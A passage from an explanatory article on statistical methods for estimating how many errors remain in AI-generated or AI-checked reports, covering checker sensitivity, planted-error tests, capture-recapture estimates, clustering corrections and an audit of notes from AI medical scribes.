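Here *p* is the reported rate in *n* sampled claims and θ is the corrected rate. The reviewer has measured the sensitivity *s* on *w* wrong claims and the specificity *c* on *r* right ones. When errors are rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about false alarms widens the interval far more than uncertainty about missed errors.

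If the reviewer measured the 60% on 50 wrong claims and the 2% on 100 right ones, the corrected rate of 1.7% has a 95% interval from 0% to about 12%, including Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples. With a perfect checker, the interval was 0.9% to 7.5%. The correction removes a bias but makes the estimate less precise.

A checker's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the formula's denominator, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every other error elevenfold. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models made the more accurate one look clearly worse. A reviewer should therefore measure the checker's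 accuracy on claims like those in the report.

Rechecking some of the flagged claims, as recommended earlier, can also greatly change the estimated recall. ACEDS gives an example in which lawyers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and estimate from a sample that 80,000 relevant ones remain unread. Recall appears to be 76%. But samples of the documents they read show that 25,000 of the 250,000 were irrelevant and that the lawyers wrongly rejected another 300,000 relevant ones. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. ACEDS also cites real reviews that O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues compared in 2024. In those reviews, sampling only the unread documents overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points.

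### Measuring a checker with planted errors

To measure sensitivity, a reviewer can plant known errors in a copy of the text and count how many the checker finds. If the checker finds 12 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. If it then reports three errors in 100 claims, the estimated true rate would be between about 4% and 8%, and allowing for chance in the sample of claims would widen that range.

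Journals have run this test on human experts for decades, and the experts have done poorly. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They found about three of the nine on average. *The Peer Review Process* summarises a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

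Doctors who check AI drafts seem to miss errors at a similar rate. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, from the PcMED Project, reports that physicians in one experiment missed, on average, two-thirds of the draft replies to patients that contained errors. Checking can still help a great deal. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition.

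Whether a checker catches an error depends a lot on the error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the description, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a single error, but an invented procedure is probably easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

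AI checkers also miss many planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a program that looks for mistakes in published AI research, and the program found 60% of 90 planted ones. In a separate test on 60 papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. That count already excludes false alarms, so it only needs correcting for missed mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contained about 438 (263 ÷ 0.6), and the program missed about 175 of them.

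That condition may well not hold. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so easy that AI systems soon found nearly all of them. In a harder set, the best system found 71 and the worst found 30. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and judged that 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences, which can make a planted error easier to notice.

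In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted different kinds of error and measured how many an AI auditor found. It found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of statements with reversed meanings. The amount of text mattered more. The auditor found 60% of the errors in small batches of documents and 2.8% in large ones, where it also reported errors that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The study was small, but its results suggest testing a checker under the workload it will actually have.

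For a fair test, someone other than the checker should model the planted errors on confident errors already found in similar reports. The wrong heart-rate threshold in the cardiology study would be a good one to imitate. The planted errors should go only into the checker's copy, so that none can end up in the finished report.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unfound errors from the overlap between two checkers. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For errors the formula is

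total ≈ (errors the first checker found × errors the second found) ÷ errors both found

Suppose two people independently read the 80 flagged claims in the 400-claim report. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second person found two-thirds of the first person's errors. If the second person also found two-thirds of all the errors in those 80 claims, the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together the two have found 14, so about one is left.

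The estimate of 15 errors is exactly right for the flagged claims, but the whole report contains 24. Neither checker could find the other nine because they are among the 320 claims that nobody read. Both checkers would also miss these nine if they read all 400 claims but trusted a reference book that contained the same errors. Errors that no checker can find don't affect the overlap, so the estimate doesn't count them. Errors are hidden in the same way when two models agree on a wrong answer.

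The estimate can also be too low when every error is findable. Suppose 12 of the 24 errors are easy, so each checker finds 80% of them, and the other 12 are hard, so each finds 20%. On average, each checker will find 12 errors, and the two will have about 8.2 in common. The formula then gives 12 × 12 ÷ 8.2, or about 18, because the easy errors make the overlap larger than it would be if all 24 were equally hard to find. If the checkers have different specialities, the estimate can be too high because their overlap is small.

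With more than two checkers, a reviewer can use Chao's estimator, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others:

total ≈ errors found + (errors found by exactly one checker)² ÷ (2 × errors found by exactly two)

Many errors found by only one checker suggest that all the checkers missed many more. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to document review, with programs in place of the checkers. Four programs ranked documents in different ways, a fifth chose them at random, and a person judged the documents they selected. In one example, the collection held 120 relevant documents. After 500 judgments, the review had found 92 of them, 40 through only one program and 33 through exactly two. The estimated total was 92 + 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval from 103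 to 145.

The estimator assumes that the programs search independently and that the number of programs finding a document follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of fairly rare events. If the average differs from one document to another, the formula gives a lower bound on the total. The random program is also important because it gives every document some chance of being found. The two people read only flagged claims, so they had no chance of finding errors in the rest.

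Bron and colleagues tested the method as a rule for stopping at 95% recall in 2,820 simulated reviews of 94 collections. When they used the estimate itself to decide when to stop, only 10% of the reviews reached the target. When they used the upper end of the interval, 70% did, and the average recall was 96%. A reviewer who uses capture–recapture on a report should therefore treat the result as a minimum and still sample the unflagged claims.

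Even a varied group of checkers can miss errors. In Litvak's experiment, 11 AI systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, and could be counted only because Litvak had deleted those passages from the papers.

### When errors come in clusters

Clustering helps a guided search, but it can make a sample less informative. When a few documents contain most of the errors, as with the fabrications in the citation re-audit, a reviewer may learn much less from ten claims in one document than from one claim in each of ten documents.

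The design effect measures the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of claims checked in each cluster. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike claims in the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different clusters, and 1 if the claims in each cluster are either all correct or all incorrect. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. The table shows results for 100 checks with an ICC of 0.2. Its last column applies the rule of three to the effective sample size.

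| How the reviewer spreads 100 checks | Design effect | Effective sample | Highest error rate if all are clean (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim from each of 100 documents | 1.0 | 100 | 3% |
| 5 claims from each of 20 documents | 1.8 | 56 | 5% |
| 10 claims from each of 10 documents | 2.8 | 36 | 8% |
| 20 claims from each of 5 documents | 4.8 | 21 | 14% |

A reviewer needs this correction when selecting whole documents or sections, or when using a few reports to judge the system that wrote them. For example, if 30 checks from each of ten reports find no errors, pooling them seems to put the upper limit on the error rate below 1%. With an ICC of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, so the 300 checks count as about 122 independent ones and the limit rises to about 2.5%. A reviewer who draws individual claims at random from a single report can estimate that report's errors without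 the correction, because the random draw accounts for any clusters.

### A census of three AI medical scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) faced all of these problems in *One note in three*, when they counted errors in clinical notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from consultations. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. The consultations were recorded with actors, simulated for research or written for the study.

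Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Some describe the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 265 distinct errors, or 352 to 529 by another method. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

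The census also provides a real example of a design effect. The panel confirmed 10.5% of the 5,898 candidates. Treating the candidates as independent gives an interval from 9.7% to 11.3%, but allowing for many of them coming from the same consultation gives 8.9% to 12.1%. The second interval is twice as wide, so the design effect is about four, and the 5,898 candidates provided only as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. With around 42 candidates per consultation, an ICC of 0.08 is enough to produce a design effect of this size.

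The share of candidates that survived depended strongly on the type of error.

| Type of error | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
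| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |
| All types, including some not listed | 5,898 | 618 | 10.5% |

The confirmed total leans towards errors that are easy to check, because the models were told to reject any finding they could defensibly refute. A model can tell whether a dose is wrong by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether a note should have mentioned something, or has made a possibility sound too definite, takes judgment. Omissions made up 23% of confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

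Some of the rejected omissions were probably not worth reporting. In a sample of 40, a model judged 26 to be immaterial or out of place in that kind of note. The panel had rejected another ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But the panel also rejected real errors. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, although these came from the ones the panel had rated most important. They also upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed findings they saw between them.

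The instructions given to the checker changed the count more than anything else the researchers tested. In a test on a fifth of the notes, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues, who build commercial evaluation tools, regard neither figure as the true rate and argue that an error rate means little unless readers know the standard used to produce it.

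A reviewer can't use a single sensitivity figure to correct a total that mixes easy and hard types of error. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong numbers and 20% of overstated claims, and finds eight wrong numbers and two overstated claims. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives a corrected count of ten for each type. Overstated claims are therefore half of the errors present, though only a fifth of those found. The reviewer needs to plant errors of each type to measure the catch rates, then correct each count separately.

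### What to report

A reader can judge a check only if the reviewer reports both its method and its results. The table shows what to include, using the example of the 400-claim report and a careful checker who found 18 of 20 planted errors.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a claim | 400 separate assertions, leaving out headings |
| What triage covered | The 80 claims with the highest risk scores, 15 of them wrong and now corrected |
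| How the reviewer sampled the rest | A random 100 of the 320 unflagged claims, three of them wrong and none unresolved |
| The standard for an error | A claim is wrong if its original source contradicts it or supports only a weaker version |
| Who checked, and what they knew | One person, who could not see the risk scores |
| How accurate the checker was | Found 18 of 20 planted errors, and a second person confirmed all three reported errors |
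| The corrected estimate | 3.3% of the unflagged claims wrong (95% interval 0.9% to 10.5%), or about 11 errors, three of them now corrected |
| Clusters | The reviewer drew claims one at a time from the whole report, so no adjustment is needed |
| Types of error found in the sample | Two wrong figures and one overstated finding |
| What the check could not find | Omissions, contradictions between sections, and mistakes in the original sources |

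The corrected estimate uses Lee and colleagues' formula with no false alarms. It is close to the uncorrected 3%, but its upper limit is above the 7.5% limit for a perfect checker because 20 planted errors measure sensitivity only roughly.

The last row matters because readers tend to assume there are no problems where a report mentions none. Fox and colleagues did not look for biased language in the scribes' notes, and they describe it as not measured rather than as zero. A reviewer who had no time to sample the unflagged claims should likewise report the number of errors among them as unknown.
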